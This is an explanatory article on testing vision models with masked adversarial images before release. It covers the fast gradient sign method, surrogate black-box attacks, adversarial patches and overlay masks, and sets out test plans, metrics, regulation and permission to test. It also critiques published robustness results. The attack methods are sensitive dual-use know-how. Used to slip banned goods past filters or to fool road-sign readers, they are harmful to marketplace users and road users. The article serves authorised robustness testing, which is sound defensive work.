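# Testing vision models with masked adversarial images before release: measurement, dual use and disclosure

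## What is tested before release, and what a masked generator does

Adversarial testing of a vision model means altering images to cause errors, giving them to the model and counting how often it gets them wrong. A vision model is a program that takes an image and returns a label from a fixed list ("stop sign", "panda"), a set of boxes around objects or, in newer systems, an answer in words. Security researchers run these tests before a developer releases the model, because ordinary accuracy figures come from ordinary photographs and don't show how the model handles images that someone has altered to make it fail.

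An adversarial image is one that somebody has altered so that a model makes a mistake while a person still sees the same thing. In the best-known example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint computed pattern, called a perturbation, to a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, then changed its label from "panda" to "gibbon". The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces the picture with both labels. The perturbation changed each colour value by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, and the two photographs look the same to a person.

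The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classes this as evasion, in which the attacker changes the inputs to a finished model without altering the model. Poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself, requires different tests.

How an attacker finds a working perturbation depends on their access to the model. A white-box attacker has the model's weights, the numbers set by training, and can use them to compute gradients, which measure how fast the model's error would rise or fall if each pixel became slightly brighter. A black-box attacker can only submit images and read the model's answers. NIST defines white-box access more broadly, to include the training data, and recognises gray-box cases in between, such as an attacker who knows a model's design but not its weights. Few real attackers have white-box access, but testers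 assume it to see how the model performs in the worst case.

Black-box attackers, who cannot inspect the target model, can build a model of their own and attack that instead. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) describes a method that starts with only a small set of images; for a digit recogniser, ten of each digit would be enough. The attacker sends the images to the remote model and trains a local model on the labels it returns. They then make new images by slightly changing the old ones in the directions where the local model's output changes fastest, ask the remote model to label these too, and repeat the process. This produces a surrogate model that the attacker can inspect, with decision boundaries close to the target's. Models hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google misclassified 84.24%, 96.19% and 88.94% respectively of the images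 altered using surrogates. These percentages are for 2016 models and can't be assumed to hold for current ones.

An adversarial image transfers when it fools a model other than the surrogate its maker used. Researchers only partly understand why this happens. Papernot and colleagues observed that the surrogate's gradients correlate with the target's, and NIST cites several papers in which different models learned overlapping decision boundaries. Whatever the cause, keeping the weights secret protects a developer less than one might expect, because the attacker can run the white-box attack on a surrogate.

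### The fast gradient sign method

The simplest recipe for a perturbation is the one behind the panda. Goodfellow and his co-authors called it the fast gradient sign method, and it fits on one line:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here x is the original image, written as a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, and x' is the altered image. The loss L, which training reduces, is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, ∇L, contains one number per colour value, which is positive if raising that value would raise the loss and negative if raising it would lower the loss. The sign function replaces each positive number with +1 and each negative number with −1, and leaves zeros unchanged. The attacker picks the step size ε.

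Every colour value moves up or down by the same amount, ε, in whichever direction increases the model's loss, L. *Rethinking Adversarial Examples* (Jabary, 2025) describes ε = 8 as a common setting on the usual scale from 0 to 255. At that setting, a value of 120 with a positive gradient becomes 128, and a value of 200 with a negative gradient becomes 192. A value of 252 with a positive gradient would become 260, which is above the maximum, so the program reduces it to 255. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) calls this step value-clipping. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer uses that answer instead of the correct label when computing L, and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

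Goodfellow and colleagues explained why changes this small can matter using a model that only computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If each of n inputs shifts by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the weights have average size m, the sum grows by ε·m·n. The total change therefore grows with the number of inputs even when the shift per input stays fixed. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. With ε = 0.007 and an illustrative average weight size of 0.01, the sum moves by about 10.5, although each input contributes only 0.00007 on average. Random noise of the same strength changes the sum far less because its positive and negative contributions roughly cancel.

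Neural networks are more complicated than weighted sums, but the hypothesis was that they behave linearly enough for the same arithmetic to apply, and the results fitted it. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with ε at a quarter of the full brightness range, a simple classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong and a deeper network 89.4%. The digits are nearly pure black and white, and people can still read them after a change that large.

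The method is fast but weak because it calculates only one gradient per image. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that the method's inventors designed it for speed and that it does not look for the smallest perturbation that works. An iterative version, which takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each, gives better results, so a model that withstands the one-step method has passed only an easy test.

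### How much may the attacker change?

Any such test must limit what the attacker can change, or the attacker could replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon and claim success. One of the two limits in use is a pixel bound, under which no colour value may change by more than ε, or some measure of total change must stay under a threshold. The other is a looser content rule, which lets the attacker change the picture as much as they like, provided a person still recognises what it shows. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, call a change that meets this rule a content-preserving perturbation.

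Early work mostly used the pixel bound as a proxy for invisibility. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker had to keep the alteration undetectable, and at the time of writing they had found no compelling case. People who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match crop the video or film a television screen to get past an automatic copyright filter, and their viewers tolerate the visible changes. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Real attacks recorded since then are consistent with this. According to NIST, the face-recognition service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks in the second half of 2020. The methods included face coverings, deepfakes and pictures of other people, none of which depends on a pixel bound.

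A pixel bound is also a poor measure of what people see. Hardly anyone notices when a whole photograph shifts sideways by one pixel, but for most images the numerical change is large by any of the usual measures. Two altered images can be the same numerical distance from the original even though one looks untouched and the other looks ruined. A small ε doesn't guarantee that the change is invisible, either. Jabary cites a study in which people picked out images with small perturbations with 85.4% accuracy.

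A bound that limits every pixel to a tiny change also describes the typical attacker poorly. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* notes that attackers rarely control every pixel of an image. More often they can change one part of a scene, with a sticker or a banner advertisement on a web page, and they care less about whether anyone notices.

Under the content rule, somebody has to decide whether the picture is still recognisable. A program can check a pixel bound instantly, and two laboratories that use the same ε have at least set the attacker the same limit. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) goes to the other extreme and proposes a contest in which the attacker may submit any picture, with no original to stay close to. An attack counts only if every human judge agrees that the picture plainly shows a bird (or plainly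 a bicycle) and the model confidently gives the other answer. Because people had to look at each entry, the organisers planned to cap submissions at ten a day per team.

Gilmer and colleagues argue that security is a weak reason to study only small perturbations, though they do not claim that studying them is useless. This seems right for testing before release, because a release test is supposed to anticipate what people will do to the model, and people have no reason to keep their changes within the pixel bound ε. Testers still use the bound because it is exact and easy to apply, and any failure it reveals is real.

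### Masks and masked generators

A mask is a map, the same size as the image, that sets which pixels may change and by how much. In the simplest case, it is 1 where change is allowed and 0 everywhere else. The program multiplies the perturbation by the mask, pixel by pixel, before adding it to the image, so pixels where the mask is 0 stay unchanged. Values between 0 and 1 allow a partial change.

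A masked generator is any program that makes adversarial images by altering pictures through a mask. The term covers three kinds of program. The first blends an overlay mask, a visible geometric pattern such as a grid of circles, over the picture at a chosen opacity, without using the model. *Seeing Through the Mask* (Jabary, Kuzhagaliyev and colleagues, 2024) took its masks from the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. The second, a region optimiser, adjusts the content of one chosen area, usually using the model's gradients, until the model gives the wrong answer. The finished area is called an adversarial patch. The third, a trained generator, is a second neural network trained to produce perturbations. *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) reports that such a network needs only milliseconds to produce one.

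The perturbations in that last paper cover the whole image, so a tester who wants to confine them has to add a mask. The three kinds also differ in the model access and computation they need. An overlay requires no access to any model. A region optimiser usually needs gradients, from the target or a surrogate, and a new round of computation for each patch. A trained generator needs most of its computation during training and little afterwards.

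The word "mask" has several meanings in this literature. Jabary and colleagues use it for the geometric pattern itself, and NVIDIA uses it for a computed perturbation spread over a whole picture. Two other uses do not involve altering test images. Gradient masking occurs when the gradients of the model under test no longer give the attacker a useful direction, which can make a weak model appear robust. Masked image modelling is a training method in which the developer hides parts of each picture and trains the network to fill them in.

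### Counting the failures

Accuracy is the share of test images that the model labels correctly. A classifier normally ranks all its possible labels, and accuracy counts only the top one unless stated otherwise. Some papers also report how often the correct label is in the top five.

Attack success rate is calculated only on the images that the model classified correctly before the change. It is the share of those images that the model gets wrong afterwards. An invented example with five images shows the difference.

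| Image | Answer before the change | Answer after the change | Place in the attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | right | wrong | success |
| Stop sign | right | wrong | success |
| Bus | right | wrong | success |
| Cat | right | right | failure |
| Bicycle | wrong | wrong | left out |

Accuracy is 4 out of 5, or 80%, before the change and 1 out of 5, or 20%, after it. The attack success rate is 3 out of 4, or 75%, because it excludes the bicycle, which the model already got wrong before the change. Counting all the wrong answers after the change would give 80%, while the fall in accuracy is 60 percentage points. A reader who does not know which of these three figures a paper uses can easily misread it.

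For a model that starts out nearly perfect, the choice of measure hardly matters. In one experiment, Goodfellow and colleagues tested a simple model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on the original digits and 99% on the altered ones. With this kind of model, the perturbation cannot correct a wrong answer, so the attack success rate is also about 99%. The weaker the model is at the start, the more the measures differ. Jabary and colleagues removed the ambiguity in one experiment by keeping only images that every model under test had first classified correctly. Accuracy then starts at 100%, so the fall in accuracy equals the attack success rate. For a ResNet classifier under a grid of circles at 20% opacity, both were 19.70%.

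In this field, red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's consent, or attacking one's own copy, to measure how it fails. Papernot and colleagues came close to this when they attacked models running on other companies' servers, because they had created those models under their own account and told the companies what they found. Running the same program against a stranger's deployed model without permission is not red teaming, whatever the motive.

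## Writing the test plan

Before altering any image, testers should write down which system they will attack, what the assumed attacker can do, which masks and pictures they will use, and how many failures are too many. These choices affect how many failures the test finds and whether the model passes, and someone who has already seen the results can adjust almost any of them until it does.

### The system under test

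Before a user's photograph reaches a vision model, other programs usually shrink it to the model's input size and compress it, and sometimes they run filters that hold back suspicious uploads. A tester can attack the model alone by feeding images straight into it, or the whole system by uploading them as a user would.

Resizing alone can change the result. If an attacker alters a photograph 3,000 pixels wide and the system shrinks it to 224 pixels by averaging, each pixel of the small picture averages a block about 13 pixels across. When a fine perturbation raises one pixel by 8 and lowers its neighbour by 8, the two changes nearly cancel. But a circle 300 pixels across from an overlay mask remains visible as a circle about 22 pixels across. An attacker who knows how the system resizes pictures can also compute a perturbation that survives the averaging, so the whole system isn't always harder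 to attack than the model alone.

Testing the bare model is quicker and gives the tester access to gradients, and the result stays useful when engineers replace a filter. It can also overstate the danger, because it assumes that the attacker controls the exact pixel values reaching the model, and someone who puts a sticker on a sign can't do that. The pass mark should apply to the whole system, since that is what customers will use. Engineers can then run the same images through the bare model to find out whether a good score comes from the model or from a filter in front of it.

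The tester also has to pick the right version of the model to test. To run a model on phones, developers often quantise it, storing its weights as 8-bit or 4-bit integers instead of 32-bit numbers. According to NIST's taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a quantised model inherits the weaknesses of the original, and the lower precision makes it less robust. A pass for the full-precision model therefore doesn't show that the phone version would pass.

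A whole system can also withhold an answer and refer the case to a person. The taxonomy describes a commercial detector of phishing pages (imitations of real websites made to steal passwords) that refers uncertain cases to human analysts. Researchers found 100 adversarial images among 4,600 such cases. The tester should establish beforehand whether a person will look at referrals in time, because that determines whether a referral counts as a failure. The plan also needs a limit on how many unaltered pictures the filter may hold back, since a filter that rejected everything would pass any attack test.

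### The attacker

In security research, a threat model is a statement of what the assumed attacker wants, knows and can change. *The Attack Generator* (Assion, Schlicht and colleagues, 2019) contains a checklist for writing one, designed with self-driving cars in mind.

An attacker may want any error at all or a particular one. For example, an attacker might want a car's software to report an empty street whatever the camera sees, to miss only the pedestrians, or to see pedestrians as smaller than they are and so misjudge their distance. Counting every error is the broadest test and the simplest to run, but it can mislead because it includes errors that let no banned item through, such as a marketplace's filter mistaking a kettle for a toaster.

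The checklist also covers whether one perturbation has to fool the model on a single picture, in a certain kind of situation such as snowy streets, or on most pictures of any kind. A perturbation that only has to work once is easier to find, and the attacker may get several tries. If each altered version of a photograph had an independent 5% chance of getting past a filter, an attacker who uploaded 20 versions would have a 64% chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts aren't independent, but a test that allows one attempt per picture still understates what a patient attacker can do. The tester should set the number of attempts in advance.

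Attackers without white-box access depend heavily on what the system returns. Some systems give a confidence score with each answer, which the attacker can use to estimate gradients. Others give only the label, so the attacker has to search for the point where it changes. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, so a cap of 50 limits an attacker far more than a cap of 5,000. In the hardest case for the attacker on Assion's checklist, they never see the model's output and have to prepare everything elsewhere.

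A sensible plan runs simple attacks on every system, adds white-box attacks where a failure could injure someone or cost a lot, and reports the two results separately. NIST's definition of white-box access includes knowledge of any defences, and a system that withstands an attacker with that much knowledge should also withstand weaker ones using the same kinds of change. Real attackers often use much simpler methods. The people behind the 100 phishing images had cropped, covered or blurred parts of them, and the researchers found no sign of optimisation. US prosecutors said that a New Jersey man used wigs to get fake driving licences past ID.me's face recognition, as part of a $2.5 million fraud. Records of real attacks include only those that somebody noticed, so they may underrepresent subtle ones.

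### Matching the mask to the attacker

Once the tester has described the attacker, the choice of mask mostly follows from what that attacker can change.

| Attacker | What they can change | Access to the model | Mask to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller editing a listing photograph | Any pixel, provided buyers still recognise the item | Sees only whether the site accepts the listing | Overlay masks at several opacities |
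| Person putting a sticker on a road sign | Part of the sign's face, using real materials | None to the car's model, though perhaps to a surrogate | A region mask on the sign, filled with an adversarial patch |
| User uploading to a chatbot | Every pixel, and the accompanying text | Many queries, and perhaps a surrogate's gradients | A computed perturbation, over the whole image or a region, with overlays for comparison |

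Like people who stream boxing matches, a seller who wants to list a banned knife has little reason to hide the editing. The seller can upload again after a rejection but probably knows nothing about the model, so overlay masks suit this case. The tester should also include crops and blurs, since real attackers use them.

The sticker's maker can't change it for each passing car, so the same sticker must fool the camera from different distances and angles and in different light. NIST's taxonomy describes an experiment in which researchers misled a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers. Object detectors, which must find the sign as well as name it, are harder to fool because the attack has to succeed in many overlapping boxes of different sizes. The tester should define the mask relative to the sign's face, so that it moves and shrinks with the sign, and optimise the patch over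 many simulated views. The mask should exclude the sky and the road because this attacker can't alter them.

The chatbot user has the most freedom, because they can set every pixel, query the model repeatedly and change the wording of the question. If the developer has also released the chatbot's vision component with open weights, which anyone can download, the user can compute gradients themselves. Vassilev and colleagues warn that a model that takes both pictures and text can fail when an attacker alters only one of them, and that researchers have built attacks that alter both. The tester should therefore fix the text prompts along with the masks. If the assumed attacker is a stranger whose web page the user has photographed, the mask should cover only the part of the page that the stranger controls.

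Using a trained generator to save time doesn't change which pixels the mask should allow.

### Choosing the images

The test pictures should resemble those the system will receive, with the same cameras, lighting and clutter, and should not come from the training data. A random sample of such pictures will contain very few rare cases. If one upload in 500 shows a weapon, a sample of 1,000 will contain about two. Even if the model gets both right after the change, the tester will have learned almost nothing about how well it recognizes weapons.

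The usual remedy is to set a number of images for each important class. As a rule of thumb, if none of n independent images fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that the model fails on fewer than 1% of weapon pictures would therefore take about 300 pictures with no failures. The tester should collect more than that, because the attack success rate excludes pictures that the model misclassified before they were altered. If the model recognises 60% of unaltered weapon pictures, the tester would need 500 to have 300 that count.

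Each class where errors cause serious harm also needs its own failure rate. Suppose the model fails on 5% of 900 ordinary pictures and on 40% of 100 stop signs. The combined failure rate is 8.5%, which seems tolerable but hides the high rate on stop signs. The harm also depends on the direction of the error. A filter that mistakes a toy gun for a real one annoys a seller, but one that mistakes a real gun for a toy lets the gun go on sale. Only the second error is worth an attacker's effort, so most of the filter's test pictures should show banned goods.

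### Setting the pass mark

The pass mark is the result that the system must reach before release. For example, the marketplace might require that at most 5% of the banned items caught before the change get through afterwards, counting an item as through if any listed mask succeeds. If sellers made 10,000 serious attempts a month and the test matched their methods, 5% would mean up to 500 banned listings a month. Expressing the percentage as a number of listings lets the people responsible for the marketplace debate whether it is acceptable.

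The plan should also set a minimum accuracy on unaltered images. Training a model to resist attacks often makes it less accurate on ordinary images, and Vassilev and colleagues recommend evaluating such properties together. The plan should name the person who decides and specify what happens after a failure, such as a delay, a repair and retest, or a release with restricted use. The formula for the calculation must be set before there are results.

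A pass mark set early may turn out to be far too strict or too lax, because nobody yet knows what is achievable. Changing it later is acceptable if the developer records the old figure, the new one and the reason. Developers may also tune the model to the listed masks. To limit this, the tester can keep some masks out of training and adjustment and use them only in the final test.

### What the EU AI Act and NIST ask for

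Neither the EU's AI Act, the main European law on AI, nor the American taxonomy gives a number for the pass mark. The Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including some used in biometrics, employment and law enforcement. Article 15, as published on the European Commission's AI Act service desk, requires these systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. It lists adversarial examples, "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", under cybersecurity. Providers, the companies that put such systems on the market, must take measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect and respond to them.

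Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not specify which attacks to run, how many images to use or what failure rate is acceptable. It leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Article 9 requires testing against metrics and thresholds defined in advance, but providers choose the values. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) compares Article 15 with machine-learning research and identifies shortcomings in the article's wording, to inform the forthcoming technical standards.

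Those standards are late. The EU gave the delay as one reason for amending the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, by the law firm Cooley, gives the new dates. The high-risk duties will apply to stand-alone systems in the listed fields from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. They will apply to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices and toys, from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

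The amendments, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, also affect who has to meet Article 15 and how. A system that satisfies certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting the article's cybersecurity requirements. Most of the AI Act's direct duties don't apply to products in Section B of its first annex, which includes cars, so the maker of a road-sign reader has to look mainly to vehicle law. An ordinary marketplace filter doesn't obviously belong to any high-risk field.

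NIST's taxonomy is voluntary. The current edition, from March 2025, defines a shared vocabulary for an attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and recommends testing with attacks designed with the defence in mind. It sets no acceptable level of risk, because that depends on the application. Vassilev and colleagues add that the field lacks reliable benchmarks, which often makes published results impossible to compare. A developer has to justify a pass mark by the harm that failures would cause, because there is no official figure to cite.

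### Permission to test

Testing a system with an altered photograph can be routine or unlawful, depending on whose system it is. A developer testing its own model on its own computers has the most freedom, though it still needs the right to use the pictures. If it rents the computers, the hosting company's rules also apply. In physical tests, any road sign used should belong to the tester and stand on a closed track, because a sticker on a public sign could cause a crash.

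Testing an open-weight copy on the tester's own machine is nearly as simple. The tester should check the licence, and can then run unlimited queries and compute gradients without affecting anyone else. The result applies only to that copy, because a company that hosts the same model may have added filters or retrained it. Owning a copy also gives the tester no right to attack the hosted version.

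The contract sets the limits for testing a client's system. The client may not be able to consent on behalf of every firm involved, since its product may run on another firm's servers or call another firm's model. Testers should ask those firms for permission too, or leave their parts out of the test.

Testing someone else's live service is the riskiest case. Laws such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the UK Computer Misuse Act make unauthorised access to computers a crime. It is less clear how they apply to an altered picture sent through an ordinary upload form, but terms of service often forbid such testing, and legal protection for outside researchers who report flaws varies. Test pictures may also reach human moderators or real customers, and the operator may change the model partway through, which spoils the comparison. Unless the operator has invited testing, it is better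 to test a copy of the model or ask permission first.

For any system that the tester doesn't own, a written authorisation should contain:

- the names of the testers, and a signature from someone with the power to give permission
- the exact system and version, with the accounts or addresses that testers may use, and whether it is a test copy or the live service
- start and end dates
- the permitted masks and physical objects, the maximum number of queries, and anything off limits
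- consent from any other company whose servers or models the test will reach
- rules for storing and deleting pictures, especially those showing people
- a contact who can stop the test at any hour, and the events that must stop it
- who owns the results and the generator, who may publish them, and what testers should do if they find an unrelated flaw

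## Geometric masks laid over the image

A generator that blends overlay masks into photographs is the simplest masked generator to build. Anyone with a drawing library and a way to upload pictures can run one.

### Blending the mask into the picture

The tester first chooses a shape, such as a circle or a diamond, and a density, which sets how many shapes fit into each row and column. Some versions also nest smaller copies inside each shape. The remaining choices are the mask's colour, c, and its opacity, a, on a scale from 0 to 255. The program draws the pattern as a mask M, with 1 in every pixel that a shape covers and 0 everywhere else, and computes the altered image x' from the original x:

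x' = (1 − (a/255)·M) ⊙ x + (a/255)·M ⊙ c

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Where M is 0, the pixel is unchanged (x' = x). Where M is 1, the new value is an average of the old value and the mask's colour, weighted by the opacity.

A black mask (c = 0) at opacity 128 reduces a pixel of brightness 200 to 100. The fraction 128/255 is about 0.502, so the pixel keeps 0.498 of its brightness, which is 99.6 before rounding. A white mask (c = 255) at the same opacity would add 0.502 × 255 = 128, giving 228. In a colour picture, the program does the same calculation separately for red, green and blue, so a pure red mask turns a grey pixel (200, 200, 200) into (228, 100, 100). Drawing programs often smooth a shape's outline by giving edge pixels a mask value M between 0 and 1. With M = 0.5, the black mask would leave the pixel at 150.

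The blend reduces contrast inside a shape. For example, two neighbouring pixels at 200 and 180 become 100 and 90, halving the difference. It also creates an edge that isn't in the scene at the shape's border, such as a step from 200 to 100 across a plain wall. A change of 100 is far outside a pixel bound of ε = 8, so an overlay only makes sense under the looser content rule.

The tester queries the model once for each combination of settings. A sweep of four shapes at five opacities gives 20 altered copies of each photograph, so 1,000 photographs require 21,000 queries, including the originals. Adding four densities and three colours would raise the number of copies per photograph from 20 to 240. Testers therefore have good reason to fix some settings after a small trial, though the choice then depends on the quality of that trial.

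### One set of images for many models

The blending formula contains no loss, weights or gradients, but the fast gradient sign method starts from the gradient of one model, and its images tend to work best against that model. When a tester gives those images to a second model, the failure rate depends partly on how well the attack transfers, so a low rate may only mean that the two models differ.

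Overlay images avoid this problem because the program makes them without using any model. The tester can produce them once and give the same files to every candidate model. Any difference in failure rates then comes from the models and from how each one resizes its input. The method also works on a hosted model that returns only a label.

The drawback of geometric masks is that the pattern doesn't depend on the picture. A circle may cover part of the sky and miss the stop sign. An attacker allowed to change the same pixels could adjust the pattern until the model failed, so the failure rate under a fixed set of overlays is a lower bound on the rate such an attacker could achieve.

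### Masks modelled on hCaptcha

Researchers tested models with overlays before this generator existed. *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations* introduced a test set based on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The test set simulated tricks people use to get banned pictures past automatic filters, including laying harmless images or patterns over the pictures.

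The geometric generator comes from Jabary and colleagues. They collected 1,600 images from the puzzles of hCaptcha, a bot-blocking service, labelled them by hand and ran several image classifiers on them. The best classifier, EVA01-g-14, got 94.39% right. Among the misclassified images, the team found both faint perturbations and visible geometric patterns, and rebuilt the geometric patterns in code. The final set had circles, diamonds and squares, plus the team's own "knit" mask, a diamond mask with overlapping shapes. The team left out a mask made of words because earlier work had shown that such masks are easy to counter.

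To choose the settings, they ran a grid search, which tries every combination from a list of values. They used 5 to 20 images per combination and a single model, a version of CLIP. CLIP models learn to match pictures with captions, and they classify a picture by comparing it with the name of each class. The search looked for settings that reduced accuracy while keeping the picture close to the original. For closeness, the team combined four standard measures:

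| Measure | Weight | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Structural similarity (SSIM) | 35% | Local brightness, contrast and structure |
| Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) | 25% | The average squared difference between pixels, on a logarithmic scale |
| Learned perceptual similarity (LPIPS) | 25% | The responses of a neural network to the two pictures |
| Cosine similarity | 15% | The angle between two lists of numbers that represent the pictures |

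The team chose these weights by judgement and did not fit them to people's ratings, so the result only roughly approximates what a person would see. The formula in Jabary's thesis adds LPIPS to a total that is supposed to be high for good pictures, but LPIPS increases as two pictures become less alike, so the code presumably inverts it first.

The score that the team used to compare masks across models has a more serious problem. It adds the quality value, which lies between 0 and 1, to the number of places the correct label fell in the model's ranking, which can run into the hundreds. The circle mask at opacity 170 scored highest, at about 310.9, and only 0.07 of that came from picture quality. The score therefore measures almost entirely the fall in rank, and a tester who wants masks that leave the picture readable should look at the two numbers separately.

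The search was too small to establish much. Jabary and colleagues report that the best density was consistently 70 and that the most effective opacities ran from 50 to 170, but Jabary's thesis gives 50 as the best density for the diamond mask in a second search. The diamond also did best in the search, but the circle was strongest in the larger tests. That difference is unsurprising with so few images, because a mask that fools a model half the time could easily succeed on anywhere from 6 to 14 images in a sample of 20.

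The second search also added a fast-gradient-sign perturbation, computed with CLIP, to the masked pictures. This generally worsened the balance between lost accuracy and picture quality, and the best settings had the perturbation switched off. The noise may have fooled the model slightly more often but spoiled the picture too much to be worth it. This is a sensible reason to leave gradient noise out of an overlay test meant to use little compute. But the perturbation came from a weak, one-step gradient attack, and a stronger one might still combine well with a mask.

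### How much accuracy the masks removed

Jabary and colleagues ran their main tests on ImageNette, a subset of ImageNet with ten classes that are easy to tell apart. One test, already mentioned, used full-size pictures that every model had first classified correctly. Another used about 10,000 pictures shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels, including ones that models misclassified, and most models had an accuracy between 85% and 94% before masking. The table gives the percentage points of accuracy that each model lost at 50% opacity.

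| Model | Circle, full size | Diamond, full size | Circle, 128 × 128 | Diamond, 128 × 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 62.1 | 34.4 | 83.2 | 60.6 |
| EVA02 | 43.6 | 26.3 | 70.2 | 55.3 |
| ResNet | 59.9 | 68.7 | 80.1 | 86.9 |
| ViT-H-14 | 49.4 | 7.4 | 85.6 | 32.9 |
| ViT-L-14 | 29.9 | 11.7 | 67.1 | 42.8 |
| "RoBERTa-L" | 62.9 | 25.1 | 91.1 | 59.7 |

ResNet and ConvNeXt are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture. EVA02 and the two ViT models are vision transformers, which cut the picture into square patches and compare the patches with one another.

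The abstract states that accuracy drops by more than 50 points "for all models". At 50% opacity, this is true for the small images, but EVA02, ViT-H-14 and ViT-L-14 all lost less than that on the full-size ones. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 1,660 images, which would give a margin of error of about 2.4 points either way, so ViT-H-14's loss of 49.4 points can't be distinguished from 50. EVA02 and ViT-L-14 clearly lost less than 50 points.

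In a further experiment with full-size pictures, the circle mask at 66% opacity lowered the scores of all five models tested by more than 60 points each. The abstract's claim therefore also holds at full size if the mask is heavy enough. But the quality value at that opacity was 0.07, compared with 0.45 for the same mask at 19%, and the team noted that a detailed study of how people cope with the masks was still to be done.

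Accuracy may have fallen much further on the small pictures partly because the full-size test kept only pictures that every model found easy. This selection can't explain much of the difference for ViT-H-14. If the easy pictures, about 83% of the total, had failed at the full-size rate, and the model had lost every other picture it originally got right, its accuracy would have fallen by about 51 points. It actually fell by 85.6. The likelier cause is that shrinking removes fine detail that would otherwise help the model recognise what lies between the shapes. A developer whose system accepts thumbnails should therefore include them in its tests.

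Shape also matters, and its effect differs by model. The paper concludes that diamonds pose the least threat at any opacity. This is wrong for ResNet, which full-size diamonds at 40% and 50% opacity damaged more than circles or squares did. ViT-H-14 lost only 7.4 points with diamonds, compared with 49.4 with circles, so a test with diamonds alone would have made it look almost immune. The knit mask was weak against every model. Even at 66% opacity, ResNet lost 27.6 points and the other models lost 18 or less.

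When the model's first guess was wrong, the correct label was often still in its top five. For ViT-H-14 under full-size circles at 50% opacity, the correct label dropped out of first place in 49.4% of pictures but out of the top five in only 28.3%, so it ranked second to fifth in about 21%. A marketplace that sends a listing to a human reviewer whenever "knife" appears in the top five, rather than only when it ranks first, would catch knives misclassified this way.

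The full results have two problems with model names. The first is the label "RoBERTa", used for models that Jabary and colleagues included because they were supposed to resist attacks. RoBERTa is a text encoder, which turns sentences into lists of numbers and can't process images. The work that the team cites for it is about language only. The labels probably stand for CLIP-style models in which RoBERTa encodes the class names and a separate network, which the team doesn't name, encodes the image. Since the mask changes only the image, the losses are mostly evidence about that unnamed network. They don't support any conclusion about RoBERTa's own robustness, and the large difference between "RoBERTa-B" (90.1 points lost under full-size circles) and "RoBERTa-L" (62.9) may simply reflect two different image encoders.

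The other problem is that the appendix probably lists one model twice, as "Apple: ViT-H" and "ViT-H-14". The accuracy losses under the two names are identical to two decimal places for every mask and opacity, so a count of the models the masks fooled should include them only once.

### The comparison of 36 models

A larger test came a year later. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 vision models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They gave each model the validation pictures of ImageNet and measured attack success rates in six categories:

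- random shifts in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
- the circle mask of Jabary's team, at opacities 50, 80, 110 and 140
- newer masks made of nested polygons, in seven settings
- the main object cut out of its picture and pasted onto a black or noisy background
- ImageNet-C, which applies 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur and simulated weather, at five strengths
- ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, sketches and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes

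The renditions in ImageNet-R, such as a painting of a fox, have no original photographs to compare them with, so the team estimated the attack success rate. They subtracted the model's accuracy on the renditions from its accuracy on ordinary photographs of the same classes, then divided the difference by the accuracy on photographs. They used the same method for ImageNet-C. The estimate is too low because it doesn't account for pictures that a model classifies wrongly before the change and correctly after it. In 684 cases where the team could calculate both figures, the estimate was on average 3.09 points below the true rate.

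DINOv2-G had the lowest average attack success rate, at 10.3%. It is the largest of a family of models trained on 142 million carefully selected, unlabelled pictures. The average covers six categories, only two of which involve overlay masks. It also includes mild colour shifts, which fooled DINOv2-G only 1.9% of the time. The rates under the heaviest masks were higher. In the table below, the hexagon mask has seven hexagons in each row and column, each with a second hexagon nested inside it.

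| Model | Training images | Circles, opacity 140 | Hexagons, opacity 128 | Average of six categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G | 142 million | 26.6% | 18.3% | 10.3% |
| SigLIP2-SO400 | 22 billion | 65.9% | 43.1% | 15.6% |
| SwinV2-L | 14 million | 12.2% | 47.2% | 16.8% |
| CLIP ViT-H-14 | 5 billion | 86.8% | 87.4% | 22.8% |
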